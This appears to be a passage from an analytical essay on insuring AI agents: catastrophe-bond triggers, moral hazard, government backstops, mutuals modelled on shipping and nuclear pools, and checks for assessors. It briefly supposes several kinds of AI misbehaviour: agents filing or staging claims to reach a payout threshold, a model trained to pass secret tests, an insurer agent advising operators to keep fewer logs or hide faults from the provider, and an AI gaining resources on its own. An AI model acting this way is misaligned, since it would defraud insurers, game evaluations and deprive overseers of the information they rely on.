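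All of this assumes that the bond pays whenever the pool needs it. If the trigger misses 30% of shared failures, the pool still has a 1.2% chance each year of owing $5 million with only $1 million to pay it. That is about once in 85 years. The European standard for insurers is once in 200, which the pool would meet only if the trigger missed no more than about 13% of failures. Investors would charge less for the bond that missed 30%, at about $276,000 a year, because it would pay less often. If it also paid in false alarms, they would charge more, and the pool would be buying payouts it didn't need.

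### A trigger for a base-model failure

Leung and colleagues suggest four events that could trigger a payout from such a bond. Whichever event is used, the bond would leave some losses uncovered and could pay out when the pool had lost little or nothing.

| Trigger | Losses it would miss | When it could pay without a matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| A long outage | Mistakes by a model that keeps running | The agents switch to a working backup |
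| A rollback to an earlier version | Faults the provider repairs in some other way | The fault affects tone but not payments |
| A suspension of the model | Damage from a model that stays available | The policies don't cover interrupted work |
| A set total of claims | Losses just below the total | Members inflate or stage claims |

The two events described earlier show the difficulty. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of its GPT-4o update would have met the second condition, and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have met the third, but neither event is known to have caused large insured losses.

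Leung and colleagues conclude that no bond exists for this risk because the market has no accepted trigger that tracks insured losses. They also think insurers and investors need more incident data, and enough losses to convince them that shared failures matter. They expect bonds to come fifth among six possible arrangements, ahead of only a government backstop. Hannover Re's bond suggests that investors will already accept a trigger based on outages, but a model that stays online and starts making worse decisions is a harder case.

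For that case, an independent laboratory could run the same payment tasks on the model every day, and the bond could pay if the error rate stayed above a set level for a week. This would catch some flawed updates that a rollback trigger misses. But the tasks would have to stay secret, or the provider could train the model to pass them. The error rate also wouldn't measure how much money operators had lost.

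A trigger can also combine these types. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests that a technical failure could move the money into escrow, to be paid out once a court confirms liability. This would reduce false payouts, but customers could wait years for their money.

### When the insured can cause the event

Agents can affect most of the events in the table, whereas nobody in Jamaica can lower the air pressure in a hurricane. Suppose the bond pays the full $4 million once 200 members have filed claims within a week, and 180 have done so. Another 20 claims would cost the pool $200,000 and bring in $4 million. In a mutual, every member would gain from those extra claims, and agents that can see the running total would know how many more they needed.

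An outage trigger has a similar weakness, because many agents sending requests at once could overload a provider already struggling. AI Frontiers gives another example of a measurable event, in which an AI on its own gains access to more than a certain amount of resources. The developer sponsoring the bond might be able to stage such an event.

Leung and colleagues rate the moral hazard of these bonds as low for the insured. That seems right when the trigger is a government order or a provider's decision to roll back an update, which a small pool can hardly influence, but too optimistic when the trigger is a claims total.

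A sliding scale would remove the jump in payout at 200 claims, though it wouldn't stop members from staging losses. Jamaica's bond pays between 30% and 100% of its principal depending on the storm's pressure. The pool's bond could pay $10,000 for each claim from the 101st to the 500th, so that 20 extra claims would bring in only what they cost. Counting claims across many pools would make the total harder for any one pool to influence, but it would increase basis risk.

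### Bond prices as a measure of risk

Some advocates of AI catastrophe bonds value them mainly for the information they might produce. AI Frontiers argues that developers of the most advanced models should sponsor the bonds, with coupons that depend on an independent safety score. A developer with better safeguards would pay less, and the public could follow the price as it follows interest rates on government debt. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed.

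The article estimates an expected loss of 2% a year and a coupon of 10% to 14%, which it calculates by multiplying the expected loss by four to six and then adding the 2% again. Under the usual definition, given by Ery and Koch, the multiple already includes the expected loss, so the same assumptions produce a coupon of 8% to 12%. Either way, five developers each paying $10 million a year would support several hundred million dollars of cover. The 2% is a guess. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that there isn't enough loss data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster, and that insurers can only borrow figures from events such as cloud outages.

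A coupon also mixes the chance of a loss with the reward investors want for bearing it. A 12% coupon might mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want six times that, or expect to lose 4% and want three times that. Pain thinks part of the high coupon on cyber bonds was a charge for novelty, but finds this charge hard to separate from the rest.

The first two bonds dedicated to wildfires, in 2018, by contrast, paid coupons barely higher than those of other bonds with similar modelled losses, which suggests that investors thought they understood the risk. Within months, a fire in California wiped out one of them, the $200 million Cal Phoenix Re. One loss doesn't prove that the coupon was too low, but it is a reason not to treat a low coupon as evidence of safety.

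Trout and colleagues make the more basic objection that developers know much more about their models than investors do, so someone must still carry out a costly assessment before the bond can be priced sensibly. A bond can't replace audits and safety tests, but it could give developers a reason to publish the results. An investor with money at stake may also read them more critically than a regulator would. Bond prices would be most useful for comparing developers whose bonds had the same trigger, because much of what investors charge for novelty would then cancel out.

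### Investors who also own AI shares

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida rarely moves the stock market, but a serious AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-related companies accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large US companies after ChatGPT's launch. Many potential buyers of an AI bond therefore already depend on the AI industry for their returns.

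Suppose an investor's other assets would fall by 30% in the disaster that triggers the bond. If the investor values money logarithmically, a dollar in that disaster is worth 43% more to them than usual. To break even on a small holding with a 2% expected loss, they would want a coupon of about 2.8% instead of 2%. For this investor, the link to AI shares therefore explains only about 0.8 percentage points of a 10% coupon. Most of the coupon would be payment for uncertainty about the expected loss.

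AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset the link by betting against technology shares. They would presumably recover the cost of that bet through a higher coupon. They might not need the bet for a smaller failure, such as the $5 million one in the example. Pain cites a study by the broker Guy Carpenter that found past cyber incidents had little lasting effect on share prices, though he cautions that future ones could be different.

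### Where the state takes the top layer

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents, divides losses into three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover the first, about $500 million. All reactor operators share roughly the next $13 billion, contributing after an accident regardless of who caused it. The government backs the rest, although the Act leaves Congress to decide how. Trout and colleagues credit this scheme with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market, and say it has earned the government a modest surplus. Critics regard the limit on the industry's liability as a subsidy.

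Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to withdraw from terrorism cover. Insurers own Pool Re, bear the first part of each loss and pay it premiums to cover the rest. If its fund runs out, the Treasury lends it the money, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for this promise. It didn't need such a loan in its first 30 years. In 2019 it sold a £75 million catastrophe bond, so that private investors would bear some losses before taxpayers did.

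The US government started its terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the September 11 attacks had led insurers to begin excluding terrorism. Some building projects had stopped because lenders required the cover. Under the programme, an insurer hit by a certified attack pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the remaining loss, up to a national limit. It charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money from policyholders later.

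Several proposals would adapt these schemes to AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. An article in Lawfare proposes that if one developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should cover the excess in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate that riskiness from factors such as computing power and revenue. This cost-sharing resembles the industry layer for nuclear power. But there are only a few leading AI developers, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could leave all of them with less money to contribute.

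Trout (2024) proposes bypassing insurers. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used, and the government would cover disasters. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but if nothing else affected the fee, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Trout also accepts that no government could pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence.

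### The moral hazard of a guarantee

Leung and colleagues rate the government backstop highest for moral hazard among their six arrangements, and the terms of the US terrorism programme show why. No government would reinsure a pool of only 1,000 agents, but the proportions would be the same for a market 1,000 times as large.

The pool collects $400,000 a year in fair premiums, so its deductible would be $80,000. In a $5 million failure, it would pay the deductible plus 20% of the rest, or about $1.06 million. The government would pay $3.94 million. The pool would get nearly the same protection as from the $4 million bond, without paying the $394,000 a year.

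A backstop would also give the pool much less reason to spread its members across base models. Without one, moving from one model to four independent ones reduces the fund the pool needs from $5 million to $1.4 million, which saves $288,000 a year if capital costs 8%. With the backstop, the saving falls to about $58,000. If persuading 750 operators to switch models cost more than that, the pool would leave them on their current model.

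Charging for the guarantee wouldn't necessarily solve this. The government's expected cost is similar for both pools, about $157,000 a year for the one-model pool and $150,000 for the four-model pool, because the four-model pool's failures are smaller but four times as frequent. A fee based only on expected cost would barely reward the safer pool. The fee would have to rise with the largest loss a single failure could cause, or the government could refuse to cover pools with more than a quarter of their members on one model.

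Refusing to offer a guarantee doesn't remove the moral hazard either. Trout and colleagues argue that governments already provide an implicit one, because they can't credibly promise to stand aside after a disaster. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to buy cover or hold capital, which economists call charity hazard. With a formal programme, the government can at least charge premiums, set security requirements or ask for information about incidents in return. Trout and colleagues report evidence of moral hazard in the US terrorism insurance programme, which they regard as a pure subsidy. They favour a scheme closer to Price-Anderson, in which the industry would lose billions of dollars before taxpayers lost anything.

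## Judging whether the insurance makes agents safer

An insurer can price its policies well, pay every claim and survive a shared failure without preventing any losses. A regulator deciding whether to require insurance, or a client deciding whether to trust an insured agent, also needs to know whether insurance makes agents do less harm.

### What to compare

In the earlier example, spending $20 a quarter on care cut an agent's chance of a $10,000 loss from 2% to 1%. Suppose 500 of 1,000 uninsured operators pay for this care. The group then averages 15 losses a quarter. Full cover would raise this to 20 if it made everyone careless, while an insurer that got everyone to take care would lower it to 10. If all the operators had already been careful, insurance could not have lowered the average below 10 and might have raised it.

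In the framework from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance lowers harm if uninsured firms take too little care and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its policies create.

Insurance may also lead firms to use agents more. In the simulation of 300 firms described earlier, adoption was 12% higher with insurance. With 12% more agents, 10 losses would become about 11. That is still well below 15, but if only 50 operators had been careless to begin with, losses would rise from 10.5 to 11.2 even though no agent had become more dangerous. The extra work may be worth the extra losses, so an assessor should report losses per job as well as the total.

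### When uninsured operators take too little care

A lack of assets is a common reason for carelessness. The operator with only $1,500 in the earlier example won't pay $20 a quarter for care that lowers its own expected loss from $30 to $15. An insurer that can observe care would charge it $100 with care and $200 without, so if it were insured, the care would be worth the $20. But it won't choose to pay $100 for protection against losses that cost it only $30 on average. Insurance therefore improves its behaviour only if a marketplace, a client or the law requires it. Trout reports that studies of polluting firms found strong evidence of this problem, and that compulsory insurance can help.

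How much insurance improves safety also depends on who gets hurt. Firms already have some reason to avoid harming their own customers, because doing so loses them business. They have less to lose from harming strangers, and young firms in particular tend to neglect disasters they have never seen. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and least with small, frequent losses to customers. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Cover for frequent small releases sometimes made pollution worse or reduced it only slightly, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm.

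Most designs for agents insuring one another deal with losses like a bookkeeping agent sending a client's $10,000 to the wrong account, and this framework predicts the least benefit for losses of that kind. These designs could still help clients who can't tell a good agent from a bad one, because an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to find out which agents are good.

Competition can hold back safety work, since a firm that pays for research shares the benefits with its rivals. An insurer that covers much of an industry keeps more of those benefits. US car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Short policies help an insurer stay solvent, but an insurer agent that sells one-week policies would have much less reason to invest in preventing losses. Suppose it could spend $50 on fixing a customer's agent and halve a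 2% chance of a loss. The fix would save the insurer $100 over a quarter but less than $8 over a week, and the customer could then take the improved agent to a cheaper insurer.

Trout also argues that established insurers judge rare disasters better than start-ups do. The insurers rely on statistics rather than intuition, they have survived earlier mistakes, and regulators test whether they could withstand a very bad year. A new insurer agent might have the statistics, but it would have no record of surviving mistakes and no regulator testing it. If it ran on the same base model as its customers, it might also share their overconfidence.

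### How hard the insurer will try

Even if operators are careless, an insurer may not find it profitable to make them more careful. The table applies the main conditions in Trout's framework to agents that insure one another.

| An insurer does more to prevent losses when | Agents insuring agents |
|---|---|
| It has a few large commercial customers | Usually not, with thousands of $10,000 policies, though software makes each check cheaper |
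| Legal tactics can't reduce claims without reducing harm | Often, if a log and a fixed rule settle the claim |
| The risk changes slowly | No, because a model update can make last month's safeguards useless |
| Outsiders can't profit from causing a loss | No, because a fraudster may prefer an agent whose losses someone will pay |
| It specializes in one risk, or its customers own it | Possible in either form |
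| It has few competitors | Unlikely, if anyone can launch an insurer agent |

Small policies are a serious obstacle. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million, and a $10,000 policy won't pay for an engineer's visit.

Automatic monitoring might solve this. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied US drivers who let an insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. According to Trout's summary, safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and they became 30% safer still once they did. This is encouraging for insurers that plan to read agents' logs. But the drivers volunteered, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less. Drivers can also change their own habits, while an agent may not change unless its operator changes its instructions.

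### The case against regulation by insurance

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most so-called regulation by insurers only limits the extra losses that insurance itself causes. Suppose a group of operators would have 10 losses a quarter without insurance and 20 with it. An insurer whose audits cut the 20 to 14 can advertise a 30% reduction, even though its policies still cause four extra losses a quarter.

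Insurers also have reasons to stop there. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower price. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat argue that although each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers have fewer losses, insurers as a group have a long-term interest in preserving risk, because they depend on it to stay in business. Other scholars dispute this. The motive to preserve risk is probably weak for an insurer agent that may not exist in five years, but stronger for a marketplace that takes a cut of every premium.

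Several kinds of insurance have poor records of reducing harm. Trout cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued rather than how to treat workers better.

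*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. In cyber insurance, the closest precedent, premiums have depended largely on a firm's size and sector, which insurers can check easily, and much less on how good its security is. A firm that improves its security may therefore save little on its premium.

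Some cyber insurers have also made it harder to learn from incidents. After a breach, an insurer may provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked firm, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts this criticism while defending insurance. Without the findings, the firm may pay less in court but suffer the same attack again.

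An insurer agent could do something similar by advising an operator to keep fewer logs, or not to report a fault to the base model's provider. That would be worse than hiding a breach at one firm, because the provider couldn't repair a fault that thousands of other agents share. A rule that any operator with missing logs loses reduces the temptation, but it applies only when someone files a claim.

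### What the defenders reply

Trout's main answer to Abraham and Schwarcz is that uninsured firms often take too little care, so insurance can do more than offset the moral hazard it creates. In an article for the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that regulators are not paid for performance and generally don't have better information than anyone else, whereas an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk.

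Cyber insurers have also improved. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and that they agree on a few required safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This is good evidence that insurers can spread a safeguard whose value is already clear, but weaker evidence that they can make agents safer, because few safeguards for agents have been shown to work across several generations of models.

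Crude premiums can also do some good. A premium based only on the number of payments an agent makes gives its operator a reason to think before doubling that number, even though it doesn't reward careful operators.

Other evidence for the defence is weaker than it looks. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. The low payout shows that they charged enough and excluded enough to make money, but it doesn't show that they prevented attacks. Trout also notes that US workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers liable and insurers sent in inspectors. But machinery and working practices were changing too, and there is no uninsured group for comparison.

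Nuclear insurers judged the risk of a rare disaster better than the government did. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure. But premiums normally include a margin for uncertainty, which raises the implied frequency, so part of the insurers' success may have come from caution rather than insight.

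The two sides partly agree. Trout thinks insurance will make AI safer only if governments design the rules carefully, and the sceptics accept that specialized insurers can prevent losses. Most of the clear successes Trout found involve mutual insurers.

### The shipowners' clubs

Protection and Indemnity (P&I) clubs insure shipowners against claims by others, such as injured crew and the owners of damaged cargo. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces the first club to 1855, after a new British law had exposed shipowners to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover. The clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

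Shipowners in a protection and indemnity (P&I) club pay into a common fund. The insurance broker Marsh's podcast *An eye on P&I* explains that a club can return any surplus but may demand an extra payment (a "supplementary call") if the fund runs short. The system depends on trust, because an owner that doubts the others will pay has little reason to join.

The clubs inspect ships, advise on crew training and set safety conditions. They can charge more, or refuse cover, if a member doesn't meet those conditions. A refused owner could try another club, since the International Group of P&I Clubs' *IGPI Sustainability Report 2024* describes its 12 member clubs as competitors. But the clubs share the part of any claim above $10 million. If they split it equally, a $50 million claim against a member of one careless club would cost the other 11 about $37 million in total, so they have good reason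 to care about one another's standards.

Afroze credits this shared cost with preventing moral hazard among shipowners as well. That seems overstated, because a member of a large pool bears only a small fraction of its own loss. The inspections and the threat of refusal probably prevent most of it. Afroze also credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea, but doesn't compare their members' ships with similar ships insured in other ways.

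### The nuclear mutual

US nuclear operators began to police one another after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They realized that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to insure them.

Trout explains that an operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. INPO's inspectors grade each plant and recommend changes, and NEIL uses their findings to set premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence.

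Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurance can't account for the whole decline, because regulators and operators changed much else after the accident. Three Mile Island already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers. Reddy writes in a newsletter on AI liability that the pool's engineers also inspect plants and recommend improvements. Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals are better than commercial insurers at getting an industry to act together. But the accident could equally be a sign that operators took inspections seriously only after a disaster.

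Since 1975, the Price-Anderson Act has included an industry layer to which nuclear operators contribute only after an accident. But the operators didn't form a mutual or police one another effectively until they had lived through an accident and started paying premiums in advance. A pool of AI agents that merely promise to pay later may likewise give them too little reason to watch one another.

### Which of these features agents have

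| Feature | Ship and nuclear mutuals | 1,000 agents on one base model |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | A small nuclear industry, and 12 clubs that vet their shipowners | Too many operators to know one another |
| Known identities | A power plant can't start again under a new name | An agent can, unless the pool checks who owns it |
| Lasting reputation | Ships and plants run for decades | An operator may replace its agent within a year |
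| Shared reputation | One accident harms every plant | One failure harms every agent on the model, but operators can switch |
| Useful inspections | Experts visit and compare sites | Software can test every copy, but may share its blind spots |
| Control over the cause | Owners can repair equipment and retrain staff | Operators can add safeguards, but only the provider can repair the model |
| Costly exclusion | A member may be unable to operate | Exclusion hurts only if clients insist on cover |

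A marketplace could supply some of the missing features by checking operators' legal identities, keeping their records when they replace an agent, and admitting only insured agents. But it couldn't give operators control over the base model. Peer pressure may therefore get them to keep a clerk or a spending cap, but it won't fix a faulty model update. Operators also have less reason to police each other than the nuclear operators had, because switching away from a model with a bad reputation is easier than policing everyone else who uses it.

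The clubs have started to cover autonomous ships. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the International Group will share claims from these ships, but that clubs will assess them case by case and expect owners to demonstrate compliance and control. That approach works for a fleet of expensive vessels, but it would be hard to repeat for thousands of agents that change every month.

### Proposals for AI mutuals

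Afroze proposes AI Mutual Risk Pools modelled on the clubs, starting with finance, health care and human resources. AI vendors and the firms that use their systems would have to join if they exceeded a threshold, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Safer members would pay less, and a pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed a problem. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a negligent member.

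Compulsory membership keeps safe firms in the pool. It also makes suspension a heavy penalty, because a suspended firm presumably couldn't lawfully keep using its AI system, though a board elected by members might hesitate to impose it. But most operators in a pool of $10,000 agents would fall below the thresholds, and larger firms might split up their operations to stay below them.

Afroze suggests that each pool pay the first $50 million of a claim, that all the pools share the next $450 million, and that reinsurers cover the rest. If a failure in finance costs $500 million and three pools share equally, the finance pool pays $200 million and the others pay $150 million each. But if a fault in a shared base model causes a $500 million loss in each of the three sectors, each pool pays the full $500 million.

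A mutual of the companies that develop the most advanced models would have several of the missing features. There are few such companies, everyone knows who they are, and they can repair the models. Trout proposes a law requiring them to hold cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, such as an AI system causing critical infrastructure to fail. They couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. A captive has little independence from the company it is supposed to check, and the same is true of an insurer agent that belongs to the operator it covers.

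Commercial insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover, so Trout expects the requirement to lead the developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool to cover them at a higher price. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does. Trout notes that US law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a rival arbitrarily and would need to publish safety standards and apply them to everyone.

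If five developers formed a mutual and split all losses equally, each would bear a fifth of its own losses, far more than a member of a 1,000-agent pool would. Its competitors would bear the rest, so they would have a strong reason to inspect it. But a developer competing for market share may not mind if its rivals have to pay, so the mutual would still need to charge riskier members more.

A mutual that insures the whole industry may prefer low standards. Under ordinary negligence law, courts often judge a firm by what its competitors do. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the others may look negligent without it, and the mutual would pay for their lawsuits. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developer liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not it was careless. A better safeguard would then reduce the mutual's claims without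 creating new ones.

### Harms that premiums can't reach

An insurer has no reason to prevent a loss that nobody will claim. Suppose agents that manage subscriptions overcharge 50,000 people by $2 each. The total is $100,000, as much as the 1,000-agent pool collects in fair premiums each quarter, but hardly anyone will file a claim for $2. The insurer will record a good quarter and may cut its prices. Trout says insurance also works poorly for harms that take decades to appear or whose cause nobody can identify. When many agents cause a loss by reacting to one another, a court may be unable to decide which developer should pay.

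Premiums also don't reflect harm above the policy limit. If an operator owns $20,000 and has a $10,000 policy, a $3 million loss costs the operator and its insurer no more than a $30,000 one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil similarly argues in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt an AI developer, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

Weil would use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an accident that cost $1 million had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 billion catastrophe, a court could add $10 million to the damages. This would give the developer a reason to prevent near misses. But someone would have to estimate that probability. Trout and colleagues also report that scholars disagree about punitive damages, partly because limiting them would make AI liability easier to insure.

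Insurers can also add to the harm of a disaster by withdrawing cover afterwards. Before September 11, 2001, US commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. The loss of terrorism cover grounded flights and stopped the building projects mentioned earlier.

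Trout and colleagues put the total economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lives and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, so it is hard to say how much the loss of insurance added. They expect insurers to withdraw coverage in a similar way after an AI disaster, because so many existing policies cover AI risks that insurers haven't priced.

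Insurer agents could withdraw much faster. If a marketplace admits only insured agents and cover lasts a week, a serious fault in a model could stop every agent that runs on it within days, including those that had worked safely. That might be the right outcome for agents that move money, but it could do a lot of damage if hospitals or payrolls depended on the agents. The marketplace could require insurers to give a quarter's notice, but this would be expensive. The insurer agent in the earlier example, with 5,000 policies and a $1 million stake, could survive a rise in the failure rate to 5% for a week but not for a quarter.

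### Checks for an assessor

The most direct test is to introduce cover in stages. A marketplace with 2,000 agents could insure 1,000 of them first, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' losses. Comparing losses before and after cover began would be misleading, because a better base model could halve losses over the same period.

Losses are rare, so the comparison would be slow. To detect a fall in losses from 1.5% to 1% a quarter by the usual statistical standards, the assessor would need nearly two years of data from both groups, and longer if agents running on the same model tend to fail together. The assessor could measure care more quickly by planting doubtful invoices among the real ones and counting how often each group catches them.

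AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that when AI developers select and pay the organizations that certify them, those organizations have a reason to be lenient. An operator that picks its own insurer agent creates the same problem, unless the insurer stands to lose enough of its own money.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Compare insured and uninsured agents on the same work in the same period | Insured agents catch fewer doubtful invoices or cause more losses per payment |
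| Count all losses, including rejected and unclaimed ones | Claims fall, but customers lose as much as before |
| Calculate what an operator saves by taking care, including any side deals | Care costs $20 and saves the operator $10 |
| Ask whom the insurer has refused, suspended or charged more | Nobody, or the same operators have returned under new names |
| Find out who picks and pays the inspector | The operator does, and the insurer has little at stake |
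| Trace a past incident from the first report to the repair | Lawyers kept the findings private, and another member had the same failure |
| Simulate a failure of the most widely used base model | The fund can't pay what it promised, or all cover ends within days |
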